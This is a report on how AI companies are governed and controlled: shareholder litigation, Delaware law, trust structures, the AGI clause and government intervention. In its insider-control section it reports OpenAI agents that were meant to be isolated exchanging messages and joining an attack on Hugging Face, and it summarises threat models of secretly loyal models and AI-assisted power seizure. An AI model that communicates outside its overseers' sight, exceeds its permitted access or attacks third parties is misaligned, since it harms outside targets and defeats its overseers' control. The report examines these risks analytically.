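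A related problem is that mission guardians such as the LTBT, with no money at stake, might pursue their own idea of the mission at investors' expense. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on this risk, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter. Only three companies have given such guardians the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, and in 2022 that board sued Unilever over the sale of the brand's Israeli business. For AI safety, guardians seem at least as likely to fail in the opposite way, by yielding when they have the power to intervene, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

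Giving public shareholders more votes wouldn't fix that, because they have even less reason to stop a profitable but dangerous project. The better safeguard is a second body that can remove the people in charge and doesn't profit from moving fast. Anthropic's trust is such a body on paper. If it fills all four of its board seats and those directors agree, they can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, even though he and his co-founders hold most of the general votes. OpenAI's foundation can replace the board that employs Altman, but most of the people who would make that decision also sit on that board. Meta and SpaceX have no such body.

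## Can shareholder lawsuits expose or deter safety failures?

Shareholder lawsuits have exposed serious safety failures, but usually after people had been hurt, and often after journalists or regulators had uncovered most of the facts. They probably deter misleading statements about safety better than they deter dangerous decisions. Going public makes some of these suits much easier to bring, although SpaceX has shown that a listed company can block most of them.

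Investors in an AI developer can sue in four main ways. Investors who claim the company misled them usually bring a securities class action, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors.

| Claim | Who can sue | What they must show | What they can win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
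| False prospectus (Securities Act, section 11) | Buyers of shares issued in the offering | A material falsehood or omission; no intent needed | The fall from the IPO price |
| Later misstatement (Rule 10b-5) | Anyone who traded at a price the falsehood distorted | A material falsehood or half-truth, told knowingly or recklessly, that caused a loss | That loss |
| Failed oversight (derivative suit) | Any shareholder, in Delaware | Directors who acted in bad faith | Money for the company, and changes to how it is run |
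| Balancing duty of a public benefit corporation | Holders of 2% of the company, or of $2 million in shares if it is listed | A board that failed to weigh the interests it must balance | Mainly a court order |

### A false prospectus

Section 11 gives investors their strongest claim. If the registration statement contained a material falsehood, the company must compensate buyers even if everyone involved believed it was true. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly, but the company can't. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York let investors pursue section 11 claims against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods such as furniture, over statements in its IPO documents about its use of AI.

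Anthropic has a good defence to many such claims, because its S-1 contains so many warnings. But a warning gives little protection if it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. An appeals court revived the investors' suit in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024.

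Investors brought that case under Rule 10b-5, but the same reasoning applies to a prospectus. That reasoning may explain why Anthropic amended its S-1 to admit that it had already missed an acceleration. If so, the threat of a lawsuit produced a useful disclosure about self-improvement without anyone suing.

A false statement about safety testing could expose Anthropic to billions of dollars in claims. Suppose its share price had fallen from $83 to $60 by the time investors sued. Each share would support a claim of at most $23, or about $22.5 billion for the 980 million shares in the original offering. With the final count of 1,127 million shares that Anthropic reported, the maximum would be $25.9 billion. By comparison, all US securities class actions together have recovered about $100 billion in the past 30 years, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course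 on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*.

Anthropic would probably pay far less than the ceiling. Many IPO buyers sold at a profit on the first day and have no loss to claim. Someone who bought from them at $111.50 could sue only for the $23 drop below the IPO price, not the whole $51.50 loss. The company could also subtract any part of the fall that it proved had another cause. If a general slump in technology shares caused half the drop, the $22.5 billion would shrink to about $11.3 billion.

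Investors must also show that their own shares came from the offering, a requirement the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is easiest to prove while most other holders are still barred from selling. Once staff and early investors start to sell, buyers on Nasdaq usually can't tell whose shares they received. The 313 million shares in Anthropic's private sale will make tracing harder. Those shares carry no section 11 claim because Anthropic didn't register the sale, but they will generally look like any other Class A shares once the buyers resell them. Investors who discover a falsehood early therefore have a much better claim than those who discover it two years later.

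IPO buyers who still hold their shares cannot recover damages under section 11 while the price stays above $83, however misleading the prospectus might be. The price was above that level at the end of November.

A fall in the share price could also lead investors to sue over a decision that made the company safer. If Anthropic had already decided on its November pretraining delay when it sold the shares, and the news had pushed them below the IPO price, buyers could have argued that the prospectus should have disclosed the decision. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had decided by then.

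### Forecasts made in an IPO

Statements about self-improvement are often forecasts, and companies have less legal protection for forecasts made in an IPO than for those made afterwards. In 1995 Congress gave companies that already report to the SEC a defence against private suits over forecasts that prove wrong. The defence applies if the company attached meaningful warnings to the forecast, or if investors can't prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. Congress excluded IPOs because investors know least about a company that has never reported publicly, and because its owners have the most to gain from exaggerating just before they sell.

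The exclusion matters for Anthropic because it based its November statement about accelerated progress partly on what it expected from future models. If Anthropic makes a similar forecast in a quarterly report next year and includes good warnings, investors will struggle to sue over it even if progress stalls. They would have a better chance of suing over the forecast in the prospectus.

The case still wouldn't be easy to win. Under an older, court-made rule, specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company left out facts that undermined it. Investors' lawyers would want to see Anthropic's internal forecasts, which are among the things it removed from METR's published assessment.

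### When a company says nothing

Section 11 covers some omissions that Rule 10b-5 doesn't. The leading case is *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil. An international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel was going to cut demand for that oil from 2020, but the company's reports didn't discuss the limit. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. Investors argued that the company had broken its duty to describe known trends.

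The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this kind of pure silence doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits false statements and half-truths. Section 11, by contrast, expressly covers a failure to state a fact that the rules require.

Suppose executives privately expect a takeoff within the next year. If the S-1 omits this, people who bought in the IPO can sue. Investors can sue over the same omission from a quarterly report only if it makes something else in the report misleading, such as a statement that the company expects steady progress, though the SEC could still penalise the company. A careful lawyer might therefore advise a developer to write a frank prospectus and then say as little as possible about takeoff in later reports.

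### Class actions over AI claims

Rule 10b-5, the federal rule against securities fraud, covers almost anything a company tells the market, including blog posts and podcasts. It also covers private companies when they sell shares, but their investors find it harder to sue as a group. Courts can presume that a false statement affected the price buyers paid on an efficient public market, while private investors usually have to prove that each of them relied on the statement.

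A 1995 law requires investors who sue to allege specific facts that strongly suggest the company lied or was reckless. It also suspends the exchange of evidence until a judge decides whether to dismiss the case, so investors normally have to make these allegations before they see any internal documents. Their lawyers therefore depend on former employees, regulators and the press to find the problem. Judges dismiss a large share of these cases, and nearly all of the rest settle.

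Evolv is a listed company that sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a knife that an Evolv scanner had missed, and reporters revealed other failures. Investors sued in 2024, claiming the company had overstated what its scanners could detect. The Federal Trade Commission made similar allegations later that year, and Evolv agreed in 2025 to pay investors $15 million. The suit may have made exaggeration more expensive, but the public knew the scanners missed knives before investors sued.

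Tesla fared better in 2024, when a federal judge in California dismissed a class action accusing it of exaggerating the safety and progress of its self-driving software. The judge found that some statements were protected forecasts and that investors hadn't shown the others to be false. A developer that says its models are "increasingly safe" would probably have much the same defence.

### What the Boeing litigation uncovered

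Derivative suits have a better record of exposing what directors knew. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Pension funds for New York State and for Colorado's police and firefighters used their right to inspect company records and obtained more than 44,000 documents, about 630,000 pages. They then sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety.

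The documents supported the funds' allegations that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't regularly discuss the subject, and received no regular safety reports from management. They also supported the allegation that the directors concentrated on public relations and legal risk after the first crash. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case against the directors continue, in an opinion that quoted internal messages at length. The judge assumed the funds' allegations were true, as the law requires at that stage.

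The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to create an ombudsman for employees' concerns. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, and there was no trial.

A congressional investigation had already revealed the main engineering failures in 2020. The lawsuit added detailed evidence about the board that would otherwise have been very hard for outsiders to get. It's less clear that the lawsuit made Boeing's aircraft safer. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't put back the bolts that held it in place.

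An Anthropic shareholder would find a similar case harder to bring, partly because Anthropic has a safety committee and Boeing had none. Shareholders must also normally ask the board to sue, unless they can show that at least half of the directors couldn't judge the request impartially. The trust's directors could say that they have little reason to protect the founders. To succeed, a suit would probably need records showing that the safety committee had stopped meeting or had knowingly ignored a serious warning.

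### Enforcing the balancing duty

Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for failing in their balancing duty. Delaware requires those who sue to own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's IPO price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify.

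OpenAI is not publicly listed, so its shareholders need a 2% stake to bring this kind of suit and can't use the lower dollar threshold that applies to listed companies. At its most recent valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion. Only a handful of investors own that much, and most of them want to stay on good terms with the company. A listing would expand this right to sue more than any other legal right discussed here.

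Shareholder lawsuits may achieve little in practice because the legal test is so lenient toward directors. Delaware courts have decided very few such cases. Directors who made an honest mistake would rarely owe damages, so shareholders could mainly hope for a court order telling the board to stop or reconsider.

Investors who want faster growth can use the same right. If Anthropic paused training for six months, a hedge fund with $2 million of shares could sue, claiming that the board had given profit too little weight. The lenient test would then help the board defend the pause.

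### What Musk's suit revealed about OpenAI

The lawsuit that has revealed the most about a frontier AI company was against a private company, and the plaintiff didn't sue as a shareholder. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had broken a promise to run it as a charity.

The evidence revealed private discussions among OpenAI's leaders about control of the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that before the board fired Altman in 2023, he had sent its independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. He also described talks the weekend after the firing about a merger with Anthropic. In private notes from 2017, Brockman doubted whether it would be honest to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk.

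Some of the evidence concerned safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by the deployment safety board. A securities filing would be unlikely to include this kind of information.

Musk lost his case in May 2026, when the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge accepted its verdict, but the lawsuit still exposed a great deal. He could pay for years of litigation without needing to win any money, and as a donor and co-founder he had grounds to sue that few others had. Private companies can face this kind of scrutiny, but only if someone has the money, motive and legal standing to sue. A public listing creates far more potential plaintiffs and attracts lawyers who will work for a share of the winnings.

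### Why lawsuits deter only weakly

Directors seldom pay anything themselves. Companies buy insurance for them, and Boeing's insurers paid its directors' entire settlement. In a class action, the company and its insurers usually pay, so current shareholders bear part of the cost of compensating former ones.

The amounts are also small compared with what a developer can gain by continuing. In the earlier example, a six-month pause while rivals kept going cost Anthropic's shareholders $375 billion. Boeing's $237.5 million settlement is about 0.06% of that. A director who cared only about the money would accept the risk of being sued. Most directors also care about their reputations, which a court opinion like the one in the Boeing case can damage, but a newspaper investigation can damage them just as badly.

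Settlements also keep evidence from the public. In July 2025, Meta's directors went on trial in Delaware over claims that they had failed to protect users' privacy. They settled on the second day, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify as scheduled, for an amount later revealed to be $190 million. Shareholders who inspect company records usually have to keep them confidential unless they sue, and even then the company can ask the court to seal sensitive passages. An AI developer could reasonably argue that disclosing details of its training methods or security would help rivals and hackers.

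Lawsuits may even make a company keep worse records. In an antitrust case against Google, a federal judge found in 2023 that employees had discussed sensitive matters in chats set to delete after 24 hours. AI researchers who expect their messages to be used in court might stop writing down their worries about a model, which would make it harder for their own managers to learn of a problem. Oversight suits give boards a reason to document their safety discussions, because the absence of such discussions from the minutes can count against the directors. Engineers will probably write fewer frank messages to each other, even as boards keep careful minutes.

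Investors also generally have no claim until the share price falls, and an oversight suit requires some harm to the company. These suits could improve behaviour after a minor accident at an AI developer, but they would be of little use if the first serious accident were catastrophic.

### Delaware's limits on suits and records

In March 2025, Delaware passed S.B. 21, a law that made shareholder suits harder. Cleary Gottlieb's *A Sea Change In Shareholder Litigation, or More Of The Same?* describes it as a response to several controversial court decisions. Its best-known provisions protect deals between a company and its directors or controlling shareholders if independent directors or shareholders approve them properly. The law survived a constitutional challenge, but as of a National Law Review survey, courts had not yet applied those protections in a decided case.

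For AI safety, the changes to inspection rights matter more. Shareholders can still get formal board records, but mostly only from the past three years. To get emails or other records, they must show a compelling need and prove with clear and convincing evidence that they need those particular documents. If a company kept no proper minutes, a court can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent.

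Under these rules, the Boeing funds could still have shown that the board had no safety committee, but they would have had much more trouble getting the internal messages that made the judge's opinion so revealing. Anthropic researchers' internal messages about an alarming test result would probably stay private too.

### SpaceX's ban on class actions

SpaceX has gone much further by forcing shareholders into arbitration, which is a private hearing instead of a court case. In September 2025, the SEC dropped its longstanding objection to IPO companies using such terms. SpaceX then became the first major company to go public with them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026).

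SpaceX's bylaws send nearly every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court. Once there is a final judgment that the court can't hear a claim, the claim goes to arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that only federal courts can hear Rule 10b-5 claims, so the Texas court must turn them away and they end up in private arbitration. Claims over the IPO prospectus can stay in the state court. In either place, shareholders can't sue as a class or have a jury.

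The ban on class actions probably matters more than the arbitration. An investor who lost $1,000 won't spend $500,000 on lawyers and experts to prove fraud, but a million such investors could split that expense in a class action. Large funds could still bring claims individually.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has also used Texas law to bar derivative suits by anyone with less than 3% of its shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at its IPO valuation of $1.77 trillion. A suit like the one against Boeing would therefore be almost impossible to bring against SpaceX, even though its shares trade on an exchange.

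Courts haven't yet decided whether all of this is lawful. Consumer Finance Monitor lists eight open questions, including whether buying shares counts as agreeing to the bylaws, and whether a company can ban class actions in court as well as in arbitration. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect legal challenges, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations if many investors file at once. But The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) cites a law professor's view that the terms, taken together, might dramatically reduce shareholders' ability to sue collectively.

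### Could Anthropic or OpenAI do the same?

Anthropic isn't known to require shareholders to arbitrate their claims, and as a Delaware corporation it would have trouble doing so. Since August 2025, section 115(c) of Delaware's corporate law has let a company's charter or bylaws limit where shareholders sue only if they can still use at least one court in the state. Most lawyers take this to rule out mandatory arbitration. Delaware companies can still require investors to bring section 11 claims in federal rather than state court, a requirement the state's supreme court approved in 2020, according to Paul, Weiss' *Using Federal Forum Provisions to Nix State Securities Cases*.

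Gavril and Tsui (2026) disagree with the usual reading of section 115(c). They are lawyers at Freshfields, one of the firms named on the cover of Anthropic's S-1. In *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses*, they argue that the section covers only people who sue in their capacity as shareholders. An investor can bring a federal securities claim after selling every share, so they think the section doesn't apply to such claims. They add that federal law strongly favours arbitration and would override any state ban.

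The law professor Manesh, in *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”*, replies that the legislature's summary of the statute contradicts that claim. According to the summary, a company may choose an arbitral forum only if shareholders can still go to a Delaware court. Manesh also finds it odd that defrauded investors would lose the statute's protection by selling their shares before they sued. Manesh's reading of the statute seems better, but the opposing argument about federal law is harder to dismiss, and no court has settled it.

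Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) reports that Delaware amended three other sections of its corporate law this summer but left section 115 unchanged. That may soon change. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock expect some states to permit arbitration bylaws to attract companies, and think Delaware will have to respond. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026), they propose that Delaware allow these clauses only in a company's charter, so that a board can't impose them by itself. That safeguard might do little to protect outside shareholders at Anthropic, where the founders hold just over half of the general vote.

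Kahan and Rock also argue that companies can already use contracts to send most derivative claims to arbitration, since those claims belong to the company. Duane Morris' *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes* describes how a Delaware court gave more guidance in August on using shareholder agreements to arbitrate disputes about how a company is run. If an AI developer sent derivative claims to arbitration, an oversight case could end without a public opinion like the one about Boeing's board.

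Investors have mostly opposed forced arbitration. Shareholders at Google and the software company Intuit voted heavily against it, and as of October 2026, SpaceX's was the only one of more than 330 IPOs in a year to include it. Manesh warned in May that if large investors accepted the terms to get SpaceX shares, OpenAI and Anthropic might copy them. OpenAI is also a Delaware corporation, so it would face the same legal obstacle as Anthropic. But it hasn't published its S-1 yet, so it still has time to see how the courts treat SpaceX.

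## Would rapid self-improvement move control to founders, business partners or governments?

Rapid self-improvement would probably give more power to the people who direct a company's AI, because they would depend less on their staff. It would also give governments more reason to use powers they already have, such as blocking a model, which they can do without owning any of the company. Suppliers of money and computing would probably gain less, because OpenAI and Anthropic each have several competing suppliers. A company could also change its legal form, but that would be extremely expensive for a publicly listed company.

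### Insiders and their staff

OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned after most of the staff threatened to quit (The Markup, 2025). Staff can also restrain their bosses. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

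AI that does research weakens employees' threat to leave only if it replaces them instead of making them more productive. Suppose 700 of a company's 770 staff walk out. If AI has made everyone ten times as productive, the company loses 91% of its research capacity and a rival with a full staff will overtake it, even though the 70 who stay can do nearly as much as the whole company did without AI. If AI agents instead do as much research on their own as 7,000 people, the same walkout removes about 9% of the company's capacity, and the chief executive can ignore it. OpenAI still seems closer to the first situation, since in September its agents needed human help with more than half of the longer tasks they completed.

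Researchers at Forethought, which studies how advanced AI could change society, have examined how a few people might use AI to seize power, even over a country. Leaders could use AI that obeys only them to replace people who might refuse their orders. Someone could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself.

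A takeoff would make it easier to keep the best AI for a few people, because a company's internal models would pull further ahead of its released ones. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month delay before release gives insiders the advantage that six months gives them today. Companies can have good reasons to delay. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. But such a restriction also lets the company decide who gets a powerful capability first. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) warns of a future in which a "small handful of companies" hold power by controlling superintelligence.

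A smaller workforce could also weaken a formal check on Anthropic's founders. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders need employees' support to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If AI did most of the work, the founders could hire fewer people and choose them partly for loyalty, and those people would cast the employees' votes.

All this assumes that insiders control their AI, and OpenAI's experience this summer suggests they might not. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes how roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Staff noticed agents communicating as early as May but didn't understand what it meant, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were behind the attack. A chief executive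 who had replaced the research staff with those agents wouldn't have had an obedient workforce. Anyone who uses AI to take power must trust the AI with that power, and a misaligned system might keep it.

Boards can push back too. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. They therefore probably rely heavily on what OpenAI's staff tell them. If AI agents did most of the research, fewer people would know enough to warn the committee.

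### The AGI clause

OpenAI once had a contract that would have moved power away from Microsoft, its largest investor, if OpenAI's AI became capable enough. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from then on.

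| Terms agreed | How the companies would establish AGI | What AGI would have cost Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | OpenAI would decide | Rights to later technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems would have to be able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel would verify it | Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
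| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The clause gave the two companies opposite interests. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it would. The $100 billion test reduced that danger, but it measured commercial success instead of what the AI could do. A company might automate all of its research long before it earned that much, or earn that much from a popular chatbot that couldn't do research.

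The October 2025 agreement made Microsoft's rights depend less on AGI. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI. It would lose access to the confidential methods behind them when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. According to OpenAI, Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology to try to build AGI itself, but the agreement limited how much computing power it could use until OpenAI declared AGI. In return for more freedom, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

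Under the current terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take to mean that the AGI condition is gone. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032, but it's no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company.

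If a takeoff came in 2028, OpenAI could no longer cut off Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. Microsoft's licence might also be worth more than the companies expected when they signed it. It covers models and products, and the April announcement doesn't mention research methods. The distinction between models and methods makes sense when people do the research, because a rival with the model still has to work out how to build the next one. But a model that can do AI research might work that out for whoever runs it. Whether Microsoft could use a model that way depends on contract terms the companies haven't published.

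### Suppliers of computing

Partners could also gain power by threatening to cut off a developer's access to computers. Normally the developer could sue and find another supplier, but during a takeoff it might lose the lead permanently if it went a few months without enough computers.

A computing supplier that builds its own AI might be tempted to break a contract with another developer. Suppose it owes the developer $10 billion worth of computing and would have to pay $15 billion in damages if it didn't deliver. If using those computers for its own research would be worth $50 billion, the supplier would gain more by keeping them and paying the damages. A court could order it to deliver, but perhaps not quickly enough. Google is in roughly this position, since it both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. Google's lack of a general vote at Anthropic wouldn't limit what it could do with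 its chips.

But suppliers also depend on their customers. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox brought in (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). A supplier that abandoned one AI developer would also frighten its other customers. And OpenAI has more alternatives than it used to. Amazon has invested $50 billion for a roughly 5% stake, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, and OpenAI plans to use Amazon's own chips for some of its work.

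During OpenAI's November 2023 crisis, Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him, which made the staff's threat to leave believable. A partner with enough computing power and money can influence a company this way without any contractual right over it, as long as the company still needs its staff.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

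OpenAI's 2018 Charter, reproduced by the policy database ETO AGORA, also promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In practice, OpenAI would have a lot of discretion to decide that the trigger hadn't been met. Jack Clark's forecast that an autonomous loop is more likely than not by the end of 2028 sounds close to the Charter's test, but such a loop isn't the same as AGI, and Clark wasn't predicting that Anthropic would get there first. OpenAI could also cite its own plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and say that nobody is ahead of it, or it could judge that its rival isn't careful enough.

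It's unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. Altman's April 2026 principles don't mention it (Euronews, 2026). He writes only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers before going further. But the promise may still have some legal force. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on that mission and explain how it would keep it.

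Carrying it out would be difficult, because helping one competitor win looks a lot like what antitrust law exists to prevent. So far the companies have tried much less. OpenAI revealed in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes a plan for the two companies to test each other's models. Neither arrangement would give a rival OpenAI's computers or researchers.

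The directors' duty to ignore shareholders' interests covers only safety and security issues, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what counts as one. If helping a rival counts, the directors would have to disregard even a huge loss to shareholders. Otherwise, they would have to weigh that loss, and after an IPO, new public investors would have good reason to object to helping the rival.

### What the US government has already done

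The clearest evidence that a government can take control without buying shares comes from June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. An executive order that month had asked developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order calls the scheme voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but after seeing a competitor lose its best products for 19 days, a company may not feel free to refuse. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

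The government has also used its power as a customer. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of it, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

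The appeals court's reasoning could matter more during a takeoff than the lost contracts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer has this ability, so the government could use the argument against any of them, and could use it more often as it relied more on their models.

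The courts have only partly restrained the government, and investors have noticed the danger. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

### Public ownership and bans

Proposals for public ownership go further. According to headlines Fortune ran beside Rogelberg's article in June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed government equity in AI companies and Trump was considering public stakes. A former White House "AI czar" called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation.

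The government has recently taken stakes in companies in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised, and got no board seat. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. The golden share is the more useful model for controlling a takeoff. A 10% stake in Anthropic would have cost $150 billion at the IPO price, and if it were held in ordinary shares, it couldn't have outvoted the founders. If the company agreed to issue a golden share, it could give the government a veto over training runs and cost almost nothing.

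Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban on recursive self-improvement would leave the company's owners in place but take away their choice of whether to pursue it, the most important decision in a takeoff.

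| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Export-control order on two Anthropic models | Imposed on 12 June; models restored on 1 July |
| Government access before release | Voluntary, under a June executive order |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Upheld in September; Anthropic has sought a rehearing |
| Public stakes in AI developers | Proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill introduced in September, not law |
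| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Proposed for the next Congress |

### Seizing the controlling shares

The US government might be able to nationalise Anthropic by buying only a controlling stake. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, starts with the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The US Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays "just compensation", so it could take the whole company for $200 million or a controlling 51% for $102 million.

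Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only the trust's share and the founders' Class F share in Anthropic, paying far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. Other shareholders might struggle to get compensation, because they would still own their shares and Anthropic had warned them that the trust might act against their interests.

The price would be hard to predict. US courts generally base compensation on what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained, which favours a low figure because neither share earns anything. But a court might look at what buyers usually pay for control. If it valued control at 5% of a $1.5 trillion company, the government would owe $75 billion.

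The president would also need legal authority. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authorization from Congress. Porcaro concedes that a court might be sceptical of such a novel method, and that engineers might leave. The founders' share might lose its extra votes in government hands, since those votes lapse if too few founders remain behind it. The government might need only the trust's share, because that share generally elects most of the board.

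Staff departures are the biggest practical obstacle to a government seizing an AI company today. A government that seized one in 2026 and lost its researchers would be left with models that soon fell behind. If the models could improve themselves, the government could keep developing them with far fewer people. Seizure would therefore become more attractive at the same time as the technology became more dangerous.

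### Undoing a listing

A private company can postpone an IPO at little cost, even after submitting a draft S-1. A listed company that wants to become private has to buy out its public shareholders, and no one has done that at a size near Anthropic's. In 2025, investors agreed to take the video-game maker Electronic Arts private for $55 billion, the largest debt-financed buyout at the time.

If Anthropic's founders, Amazon and Google kept their shares, about 37% of the company, a buyout would have to cover the other 63%, worth $945 billion at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. Buyers usually have to offer more than the market price, and a 30% premium would raise the total to about $1.23 trillion, 13 times what Anthropic raised in its IPO. If the buyers borrowed half of it at 8%, the interest would be about $49 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion.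 The buyout would also use money that the company needed for computers.

A takeoff would make the purchase even harder. Shareholders would suspect that founders who wanted to buy them out knew a takeoff was coming, just as investors suspect that a company selling shares knows they are overpriced, so they would hold out for a higher price. Founders leading a buyout would also need approval from independent directors and a majority of the votes cast by other shareholders to get Delaware's full protection against lawsuits.

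Even after leaving the stock exchange, a company generally has to keep reporting to the SEC until it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record, far below the 2,000 that can trigger the duty. To stop reporting, Anthropic would probably have to buy out most of the staff who hold shares in their own names.

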